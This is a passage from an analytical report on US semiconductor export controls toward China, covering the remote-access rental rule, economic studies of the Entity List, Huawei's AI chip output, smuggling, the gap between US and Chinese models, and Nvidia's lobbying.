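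The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested instead that Commerce was completing the rule and could use it to answer its critics. Treasury may have taken over a Commerce draft, or Commerce may have wanted to distance itself from a rule it disliked. The day before BIS released the rule, Treasury Secretary Bessent asked on television whether Nvidia had been pressing "seemingly illicit sales" to increase its earnings, which suggests he, at least, wanted a tougher line.

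Bessent also speaks for the United States on the trade truce. A Chinese official could therefore see the rule as a move in the trade talks, even if Treasury only meant to keep chips from Chinese developers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but a week later China extended its mineral waiver.

Both governments still have time to bargain. The truce expires on January 10, public comments on the rule close on January 19, and the mineral waiver ends on January 27. Existing rentals don't need licenses until February 17, so China could bring back its mineral ban before most Chinese companies lose rented chips. BIS could also still revise the rule or approve licenses generously.

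### How much do Chinese companies rent?

When BIS announced the rule, it did not estimate how much computing power was involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). But rental matters to some of the largest Chinese developers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers.

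The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about five times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October, though the figures aren't directly comparable because cloud contracts can run for years. Some of the delays may affect customers with no connection to China, because operators in the five named countries now need licenses to import chips for anyone.

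### Does rental restrain China or supply it?

The argument for allowing rental is that it keeps Chinese developers dependent in a way the United States can exploit. Hirschman's reasoning favors rental over sales, because a supplier can cut off access to a rented chip but can't take back one it has sold. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Huawei gets neither the money nor the experience of serving a demanding customer. If data center operators had to report on their customers, American officials would also learn who was training large models and roughly how large they were. They would lose most of this information if the training moved to China.

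The opposing argument is that the model matters most, and it ends up in China. The US government can stop future training runs by cutting off access, but Chinese developers would keep the models they had already trained. BIS warns that access to this much computing power could help in developing weapons and in cyber-espionage. Chinese chips are further behind in training models than in running them, so rental helps Chinese developers most with training. In the basic race model, renting 2,000 chips for six months reduces the American lead about as much as owning them for those six months would.

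If Chinese developers can't rent computing power, SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models in China and run them abroad, AIAIAI.FYI reports. Foreign operators would then no longer see the training. The developers would also have to compete for a more limited supply of good chips, which is what supporters of the rule want.

The table lists evidence that could help to settle the disagreement.

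| Evidence | Result that would favor allowing rental | Result that would favor restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips' share of the computing power used to train leading Chinese models | Small | Large |
| What operators can find out about Chinese customers | The real owner and the kind of work | Only the name of a local company |
| Former renters' orders for Chinese AI chips after February 2027 | Rise sharply | Barely change |
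| Chinese models trained after February 2027 | Keep pace with American ones | Fall further behind |

The share of training done on rented chips would be the most useful of these, and data-center operators already have much of the information. License applications may give BIS some of it by February. The quality of later Chinese models will be harder to interpret, since it also depends on smuggling, H200 imports and better training methods. Orders for Chinese chips may rise anyway, because the Chinese government is already pushing companies to buy them, so a fairer test would compare companies that rented heavily abroad with those that rented little. If the heavy renters turned to Huawei much faster after February, the rule would probably be part of the reason.

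## Industry data on what the restrictions did

Data-center operators keep most of their records private, but economists have used public data from customs offices, stock exchanges and patent offices to estimate how American restrictions affected companies in the US and China.

The restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers' access to computing power. They may also have sped up substitution, as Chinese buyers found other suppliers and Chinese firms developed replacements. And they may have led companies or governments in either country to spend more on AI. These effects are separate and could all be real at once, though people who argue over whether controls "work" or "backfire" often treat them as one. In the basic race model, slower access would widen the American lead now, and substitution would shrink it later.

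Most of the research compares firms affected by a restriction with similar firms that weren't. If revenue then grew by 2% a year in the first group and 12% in the second, the researchers would attribute the 10-percentage-point difference to the restriction. That is correct only if both groups would otherwise have grown equally fast, which is hard to be sure of because BIS doesn't choose its targets at random.

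### American suppliers

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but not to a blacklisted customer.

In the 20 days after an announcement, the affected suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average loss in market value was $857 million per company, or about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers. The accounts of 126 affected suppliers show that revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to similar firms, with no significant cut in capital investment. In the three years after a customer's listing, these companies did not replace the lost business with new customers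 at home or in allied countries.

The suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not blacklisted, and formed fewer new ones. The paper reports a 60% to 68% drop in new relationships, but its coefficients imply a drop of about 38% to 41%. In trade expectations theory, this matters more than the lost revenue, because a Chinese company that had done nothing to attract BIS's attention could still lose its American supplier.

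The study overstates the damage to American industry as a whole if the comparison firms picked up some of the lost business, and understates it if they also became wary of China. The $130 billion is only investors' guess about future profits, made mostly before the AI boom.

Chip companies often warn that losing Chinese revenue will leave them less money for research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tested this on the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks. It used their earnings calls to separate those affected by the Huawei listing or the October 2022 controls from the rest, and found no effect on innovation. With only 30 companies, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. American exporters have also become more exposed to controls, with the share of exports subject to them doubling between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*,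 a US Census Bureau working paper.

### Blacklisted Chinese firms

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) gives the largest estimate of harm to Chinese firms. It tracks 149 blacklisted firms from 2012 to 2024 and compares them with firms in the same industries that BIS had not yet blacklisted or never did. On average, blacklisting reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The fall in revenue grew from 35% in the first year after blacklisting to 82% in the fifth, although only firms that BIS blacklisted before 2020 have data for all five years.

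The study found no significant effect on solvency, but it included only firms with at least three years of accounts after their listing, so it can't show how many closed. It also covered only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. The average firm in the sample had about 640 employees before BIS blacklisted it, so the results may not apply to a company like Huawei, which has more money and state support.

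Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found much milder effects. They matched blacklisted companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges with similar companies that BIS had not blacklisted, using data from 2015 to 2022. In the first year, the blacklisted companies' assets fell by about 6%, their government subsidies rose by about 23% and their research spending did not change significantly. When Hayakawa and Yang used a second statistical method, they found no significant fall in assets.

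The results differ partly because Hayakawa and Yang looked mainly at the first year. They also counted every company in a corporate group as blacklisted, even if BIS had named only one, which would make the measured effect smaller. Subsidies and stockpiles can also hide the harm for a while. Hayakawa and Yang found that companies facing near-automatic refusal received more subsidies, while those that could still apply case by case built up their inventories.

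### Did the restrictions lead to more invention?

Studies differ on whether the restrictions raised or lowered companies' research spending and patenting. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that blacklisted companies spent more on research and applied for more patents. Their study covered publicly traded companies from 2017 to 2022, much as Hayakawa and Yang's did.

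Hayakawa and Yang suggest one reason earlier studies found an increase. Many measured research spending as a share of a company's assets. If a company spends 6 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million, its ratio is 6%. If its assets shrink to 94 million, the ratio rises to about 6.4%, even though its research spending hasn't changed.

In *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), the World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues compared 182 blacklisted firms with firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. Blacklisting reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one. The whole loss came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that blacklisting hurt research by breaking up partnerships as well as by stopping shipments. The data end in 2021, so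 they offer little evidence about the chip controls of 2022 and later.

The best evidence that export restrictions can backfire comes from a 2007 rule, in which BIS began to require licenses for certain exports that might help China's military. BIS had proposed to control 77 categories of goods but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

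Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected importers' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers' patents in the controlled technologies rose by 361%, but this was an increase of only 0.07 patents per supplier per year, which implies a rise from about 0.02 to 0.09.

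BIS decided which goods to drop by looking at their military uses, how much of them the United States exported and whether other countries sold them. The importers of the dropped goods may therefore have differed from the others in ways that affected their research. When Liu and his co-authors matched firms more closely, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also had to infer who supplied whom before 2007 from 2014 tax invoices. Most of the goods were much easier to replace than an EUV machine.

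Separating suppliers from customers resolves some of the disagreement. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, used patent citations to trace which technologies build on which others. They found that blacklisted Chinese firms and the firms that used their technology became less profitable and less innovative. Firms whose technology the blacklisted firms used became more productive and did more original research. Cao and her co-authors found the same split in patents. Investors apparently expected this split. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that blacklisting lowered the share prices of the targets' American suppliers by 2.93% and raised those of their Chinese suppliers by 3.48%.

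This pattern fits Huawei, which lost phone sales while the Chinese chip companies it invested in gained a customer. For AI, it implies that restrictions can hurt Chinese developers while helping Chinese chipmakers.

### Dependence was already falling

Han and his co-authors also measured how closely the two countries' technologies were connected. They compared how readily each country's patents cited the other's with how readily they cited domestic ones. The two countries would be completely decoupled if neither's patents ever cited the other's, and completely integrated if each country's patents cited foreign work as readily as domestic work.

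By this measure, the two countries became steadily more integrated between 2000 and 2021. China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009 and then declined, long before the chip controls. In the sectors that were more decoupled, Chinese firms produced more patents but were less profitable, less productive and worth less to investors. Han and his colleagues compare this to reinventing the wheel. American firms showed little reaction.

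*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) used a different method, matching phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with phrases in 38 million scientific papers to see which countries' research the patents drew on. It also concludes that China has become more self-reliant. Both methods are limited because they count ideas, and a chipmaker that needs only a few foreign ideas may still be unable to work without one foreign machine.

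American companies may also be sharing less technical knowledge with China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with other fields. Published applications explain how inventions work, so Chinese engineers may have learned less from American companies. The companies may have filed fewer applications simply because they no longer expected to sell in China.

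### Finding other suppliers

Blacklisted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers fairly quickly. Crosignani and his co-authors compared them with other Chinese companies that bought from the United States. The blacklisted companies formed roughly 50% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Existing suppliers in countries allied with the United States also earned about 14% to 17% more revenue than similar firms. But the study counts every supplier equally, so a company that replaced an advanced American chip with a much worse Chinese one would appear to have found an adequate substitute.

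*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission study, compared exports of restricted products to China with exports of unrestricted products and exports to other countries, using monthly data from 2017 to August 2024. It found that American controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. The controls had no significant effect on American exports of chip-making tools, but other countries' tool exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. Tool exports from the European Union rose by 139% and those from Japan by 65%.

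In 2024 China bought about $50 billion of chip-making equipment, 35% more than in 2023, according to the industry association SEMI. Total investment in Chinese chips dipped slightly in early 2025, but spending on equipment still rose by more than 53%, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. It also cites a Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that Chinese government support for chips will total more than $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. The rise in equipment spending was the opposite of what the American government intended, but it doesn't show that China got the tools the United States wanted to withhold. Customs codes put machines for old and new kinds of chip in the same category. Chinese factories may also have been stockpiling because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own rules.

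Chinese chips have most clearly replaced foreign ones among older types, which American rules mostly don't restrict. Between 2014 and 2025, China's capacity to make these older chips grew four times as fast as world demand, and China now has about half the world's capacity, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Chinese buyers reportedly switched to them partly to protect themselves against future controls. China's total chip output is therefore a poor measure of its progress in AI. Official statistics put that output at about 451 billion integrated circuits in 2024, up 22%, but the total counts a washing machine chip the same as an AI processor.

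### How many AI chips can China make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis later put the number at about 800,000. The gap comes partly from Ascend processors made by TSMC, which produced an estimated two million or more before 2025 for a customer believed to have passed them to Huawei in breach of American rules. Huawei could keep packaging these for some time afterward, so its sales overstated what SMIC could manufacture.

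The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, joins two processors in one package. It performs about 780 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second:

Ascend 910C: 780 × 16 = 12,480

The Huawei chip has 79% of the H200's TPP, and its memory is about two-thirds as fast. Huawei reportedly planned to make 600,000 of these chips in 2026, which together would have less processing power than the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong. Its next chip, the Ascend 950, was due to perform about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of only 8,000. Huawei may have accepted a slower chip because it is easier to make in large numbers.

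Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and can outperform Nvidia's previous-generation 72-chip system, but it uses about four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a problem for Huawei than it would be for an American company. The system also needs more chips, which SMIC has to make without EUV machines. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips were usable, up from about 20% a year earlier.

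Memory may be a tighter limit. Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. Huawei had stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 controls and has designed its own memory for newer chips, so it may have been able to make more chips than that.

Chinese chips can already do much of the work of running models. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) describes a test in which Huawei and a branch of China Mobile ran an AI system on Ascend chips to do work well suited to the H200. Chen Jing, a Chinese analyst quoted in the article, estimated that existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' operations for another six to 12 months. He expected more difficulty with training their next leading models, which would need thousands of chips working together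 for months. Global Times is a state-run newspaper with an interest in making China look resilient, so this admission of difficulty is somewhat more credible.

### Smuggled chips and total computing power

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were all H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, they had nearly as much processing power as the one million H20s that analysts expected Nvidia to sell in China that year. Across the full range, smuggling could have supplied anywhere from a small fraction of the computing power that the H20, the main legal chip, did to more than the H20 did.

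Estimates of each country's share of the world's computing power are also rough. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States and about 15% was in China. Its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have reasons to keep their data centers secret. The figures are also based on location, so a data center in Malaysia used to train a Chinese company's models counts toward Malaysia's share.

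China's share could fall even as its production grows. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide about 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027. Nvidia's chips were improving faster, and TSMC could make many more of them. McGuire favors strict controls, and his forecast assumes that SMIC won't find a way to expand much faster.

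Together, these figures make it likely that the controls have slowed Chinese access to computing power. Statements from Chinese companies also point to a shortage. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips.

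### The gap between the best models

A shortage of chips should eventually affect the quality of Chinese models. Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines many tests, and reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Supporters of controls can argue that the gap between American and Chinese models would have closed without them, and opponents that controls haven't widened it much. Chips are only one influence on the gap. Chinese developers have found ways to train models more cheaply, and they can learn from American research and from American models' answers. Controls also take time to have an effect, because a model released in 2024 may have been trained on chips bought legally in 2022 or 2023.

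Test scores are an uncertain measure of the gap because developers sometimes tune models to do well on well-known tests, which can make a weaker model look closer to the best ones than it is. American companies also keep some of their best models private, so the gap between public models may be smaller than the real one. Comparing models also leaves out how much each country can use them. If two countries had equally good models, the one with five times the computing power could run five times as many copies.

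### Does American spending respond to China?

American AI companies seem to spend on AI mainly to compete with each other. In July 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of spending too little on AI was much greater than the risk of spending too much. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. Both companies were competing with OpenAI and Microsoft for customers and researchers, and would have done so even if no Chinese company had a leading model.

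DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was a rare test of whether a Chinese advance would change American spending. Its R1 model seemed to have cost much less than its American rivals. Investors at first expected companies to need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft had already announced plans to spend $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year. Meta announced up to $65 billion four days after R1 came out, and within another two weeks Alphabet and Amazon had announced about $75 billion and $100 billion. These were large increases, but the companies' spending had also risen steeply in 2024, and they mostly attributed their plans to customer demand. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have slowed their spending, and there is little sign that it sped it up.

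Competition with China has a clearer influence on the American government. Fear of depending on Taiwan and falling behind China helped win support for subsidies to American chip factories. Officials also cite China when trying to speed up permits for data centers and power plants, which may let companies spend sooner. But the factory subsidies, at more than $50 billion over several years, are small compared with the roughly $320 billion that those four companies planned to spend in a single year.

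The controls raised China's spending on chip factories and tools, but they probably reduced what its internet companies could spend on AI chips, as they did at Tencent. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Like the American companies, it was responding partly to domestic rivals, in this case DeepSeek and ByteDance.

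The third effect, faster spending by both sides, therefore has the weakest evidence. If American companies would build data centers at about the same speed without a Chinese rival, changing the rules on chip sales can do little to slow them. Changing the rules could still affect how fast China builds and how much each government helps.

### There is no China without controls

Studies of individual firms can show which firms a restriction hurt or helped more, but not what the restrictions did to China as a whole. If American controls frightened all Chinese companies into buying Chinese chips, the blacklisted companies and the comparison companies would both change, and comparing them would miss the change they shared. The same would happen if the Chinese government responded by subsidizing the whole industry.

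Studies of China as a whole have to compare it before and after a date, while much else was also changing. For example, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) counts how often programmers copied public software projects in the weeks around four American policy changes, comparing projects related to language models with other projects. One was the October 2022 controls, but ChatGPT's release soon afterward would have raised interest in language models anyway. The study also infers programmers' regions from the time of day, so it can't distinguish Beijing from Singapore, which is in the same time zone.

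The solar industry offers a rough substitute for the missing comparison. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that the United States never restricted the equipment used to make solar cells, which is similar to some chip-making equipment but simpler. China came to dominate production of that equipment anyway, and Naura, one of the leading producers, is also a leading Chinese maker of chip tools. As with electric cars, this suggests that China would have tried to replace foreign chip tools even without controls. It doesn't show how quickly, since chip tools are much harder to make.

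The estimated effect of the controls depends heavily on what would have happened without them. As a hypothetical example, suppose China now has 100 units of AI computing power, 40 of them from its own chips. The table gives two guesses about how much it would have had without controls.

| | Actual | Without controls, guess A | Without controls, guess B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | 60 | 220 | 90 |
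| Chinese chips | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 250 | 110 |

If guess A is right, the controls left China with 60% less computing power than it would have had and added only 10 units of domestic supply. If guess B is right, they left it with 9% less and doubled its domestic supply. Better counts of Huawei's output or of smuggled chips would make the first column more accurate, but they would not show which guess is closer to the truth.

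## Company lobbying over chip sales

Controls that slow Chinese AI also reduce American companies' sales, and some of those companies have lobbied hard to loosen the controls. The commercial peace thesis depends partly on such companies restraining their governments. In the chip trade, they would have to win looser rules, and those rules would have to calm the race. There is fairly good evidence that companies helped loosen some rules, but much less evidence that this calmed the race.

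### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia did little lobbying until the controls began to cost it a lot of money. In the first quarter of 2024 it paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. A year later it spent close to $1 million in a quarter.

Estimates of Nvidia's total lobbying spending differ. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* describes a campaign of nearly $10.5 million to protect technology sales to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped run it, partly through the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found that Nvidia's own team had reported $4.97 million for 2025, and could not trace $3.7 million of the CBS total. Companies report one sum for all their lobbying,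 so the $4.97 million includes other subjects.

Either sum is small compared with the business at stake. Nvidia could have made as much as $50 billion in a year from AI chip sales to China, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. If half of that were profit, $5 million of lobbying would pay for itself if it raised the chance of open sales by just 0.02 percentage points. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how well Nvidia's lobbying worked from the amount it spent.

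Access to officials probably mattered more. CBS's sources said Teter spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dealt with President Trump directly, and lobbying disclosures don't list conversations like these.

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market. In 2023 Huang made a commercial case for keeping it: "There is no other China, there is only one China" (quoted by Bradford and colleagues). By 2025 he was making a security case. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that he told Trump the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Without Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers would write their software for Huawei's system instead of Nvidia's CUDA.

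The company studies support part of this argument, since American restrictions did bring business to Chinese suppliers. But Huang's plan works only if the Chinese government accepts the dependence, and China's limits on the H20 and H200 suggest that it won't. Dependence also gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut off supply, which Nvidia has usually opposed.

### Other American and European companies

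AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, takes a similar position. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in September 2025 that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled", but argued that American companies should not miss the chance to spread their technology abroad. AMD won approval to sell its MI308 chip in China when Nvidia regained permission to sell its H20 there.

ASML's argument about tools was much like Huang's about chips. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said of Chinese companies in 2023: "If they cannot get those machines, they will develop them themselves." The American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA complained instead that foreign rivals could still make sales that American rules denied to them. The rise in other countries' tool exports to China suggests they were right. But the US government could fix the problem by loosening its own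 rules or by getting allies to tighten theirs, and in January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked for more controls that allies would share. Companies that profit from trade with China can therefore lobby for other countries to restrict it too.

Cloud companies have both opposed and supported limits on chip sales. Microsoft and Oracle criticized the AI diffusion rule, which would have limited the data centers they could build abroad. Microsoft later supported a bill to give American customers priority over Chinese ones for scarce chips, and Amazon's cloud division reportedly did too.

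Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has argued most consistently for strict controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2025 essay that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips, and that this could decide whether the United States kept a lasting lead. A year later he compared selling H200s to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

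Anthropic stands to gain from export controls because they weaken its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. But its position also has financial downsides. In 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, which one executive estimated would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It also depends partly on chips from Nvidia, which agreed that year to invest up to $10 billion in it. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated concern about security are both reasons to support controls, so its lobbying isn't evidence of which matters more.

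Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and Nvidia spent $1.25 million, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic was also lobbying on subjects such as copyright and defense contracts, so these figures don't show that supporters of chip controls now outspend opponents. The published totals aren't always comparable either. By Stan's figures, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI together spent $4.4 million that quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts their spending in the following quarter at about $7.5 million and calls this a 22% increase, which implies an earlier total of about $6.1 million. POGO may have counted payments to outside lobbying firms that Stan's figures leave out.

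| Company | Position on sales to China | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Allow more chips | Revenue, and developers who stay with their software |
| ASML | Avoid further limits on tools | Revenue, and slower growth of Chinese rivals |
| American toolmakers | Apply the same limits to everyone | No loss of customers to foreign rivals |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Serve American buyers first | Earlier delivery of scarce chips |
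| Anthropic | Restrict more chips | Weaker Chinese competitors and more chips for itself |
| Alibaba, ByteDance | Allow imports | Better chips for training |
| Huawei | No public campaign | Customers who can't buy from Nvidia |

### Chinese buyers and suppliers

Chinese companies rarely campaign in public against their government's policy, so their influence is harder to trace. Officials do consult them, and in December 2025 reportedly asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would need. The limited imports that followed were a compromise between these buyers and domestic suppliers.

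Those suppliers have benefited from both governments' restrictions. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer, was more than 40 times higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier. Huawei has also been trying to reduce reliance on CUDA. In September 2026 it moved its own chip software to open-source development, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026).

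Alibaba and Baidu both buy AI chips and design their own, so import limits hurt their cloud businesses but help their chip businesses. They may therefore oppose the limits less strongly than a company that only buys chips.

Bradford and her colleagues argue that no government can ignore its technology companies, but that companies restrain the American government more than the Chinese one. American companies can fund campaigns and lobby Congress and several departments at once, while Chinese companies mostly comply once their government has chosen a policy. If this is right, commercial interests restrain the rivalry mainly on the American side. The Chinese government can even take advantage of this by threatening American companies, which will then lobby Washington for better relations.

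### Two bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. In September 2025 its supporters called it a "measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution" to shortages, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). Republicans had proposed the bill, but Nvidia portrayed it as the work of left-wing "A.I. doomers".

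The Senate put the measure in its version of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In December, congressional negotiators left it out of the final version. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a massive victory for the company. Huang met Trump and Republican senators on December 3, but Bloomberg Law reported the decision the same day, so any influence he had probably came before those meetings.

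The White House also opposed the bill, according to Parameter's *Nvidia NVDA stock White House opposes bill limiting China chip exports*. Nvidia may have persuaded it, or it may have wanted to keep control of chip sales for its own talks with China. The rest of the defense bill suggests that the White House's view mattered more than industry's. The final version did limit American investment in Chinese technology, including AI and chips. Business groups had resisted a similar proposal in 2022, according to Bradford and her colleagues, but Trump was willing to sign this one.

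Nvidia's opposition also failed to end the pressure for new laws. Senators soon proposed the SAFE Act, which would have barred the Commerce Department for 30 months from licensing any chip better than those it already allowed. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip sales as it can block arms sales.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have a way of checking their location, to make smuggling harder. Nvidia argued that compulsory tracking or remote shutdown features would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. In December, it said it had developed location-checking software that customers could choose to install. The bill had not passed either house by the end of 2025, but Congress passes only a few percent of introduced bills,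 so this is weak evidence of Nvidia's influence. The GAIN AI Act is a better test because the Senate had already adopted it, so someone had to act to remove it.

### From the H20 to the H200

Huang's meetings with Trump are easy to link to later decisions, but the links can be misleading. In early April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. The White House then dropped a plan to restrict the H20, according to Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). On April 9, the day the story appeared, the government told Nvidia it would need a license to sell the chip after all.

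In July, Nvidia regained permission to sell its H20 chip in China. *Great Power Antinomies* credits Huang's personal lobbying, whereas Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks over rare-earth magnets. Earlier that month, the Commerce Department had lifted its restrictions on chip-design software, S&P Global reported. Nvidia doesn't sell that software, so its lobbying can't explain the earlier decision, but the trade talks can explain both. Huang did help settle the terms of the H20 sales. Trump said in August that he had asked for 20% of the revenue and that Huang had talked him down to 15%.

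In the autumn Huang wanted permission to sell a weaker version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. He had the same access to Trump as before, but The Wall Street Journal reported that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, persuaded the president not to offer the chip to Xi at Busan.

Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025) reports that Huang met Trump again on December 3. Five days later, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. The timing suggests that Huang helped persuade him. But officials had reportedly concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems, and the government wanted a share of the revenue. Former officials worried about trading national security decisions for money or trade concessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The United States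 had previously refused to bargain with China over its export controls.

The evidence of company influence on the details is more direct. Teter told congressional investigators that around early 2026 he received proposed security conditions for H200 sales from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. He passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits. At Kessler's request, he then presented the companies' position on a call with several US government departments, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026).

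Regulators often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but they less often let the intended targets of a security rule comment on a draft through the company that wants to sell to them. The committee's summary, which its Republican majority wrote, shows that the Chinese buyers had input but not whether BIS accepted any of the edits.

| Decision | What Nvidia wanted | Result for Nvidia | Other explanations |
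|---|---|---|---|
| H20, April 2025 | To keep selling it | Lost | Fear of Chinese AI after DeepSeek's success |
| AI diffusion rule, May 2025 | Withdrawal | Won | A new president, and opposition from cloud companies |
| H20, July 2025 | To resume sales | Won | China's supply of magnets |
| Weaker Blackwell, October 2025 | Permission to sell | Lost | Advisers' security concerns |
| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | No new law | Won | White House control over trade talks |
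| H200, December 2025 | Permission to sell | Won | Huawei's progress and government revenue |

Nvidia got what it wanted in four of these six decisions, and each time the White House had its own reasons to agree. Lobbying probably affected which chips China could buy, when, and on what terms, but it did not end the basic policy of withholding the best ones.

### The reversal of November 2026

CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns, board of directors announce* reports that Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after an alleged affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

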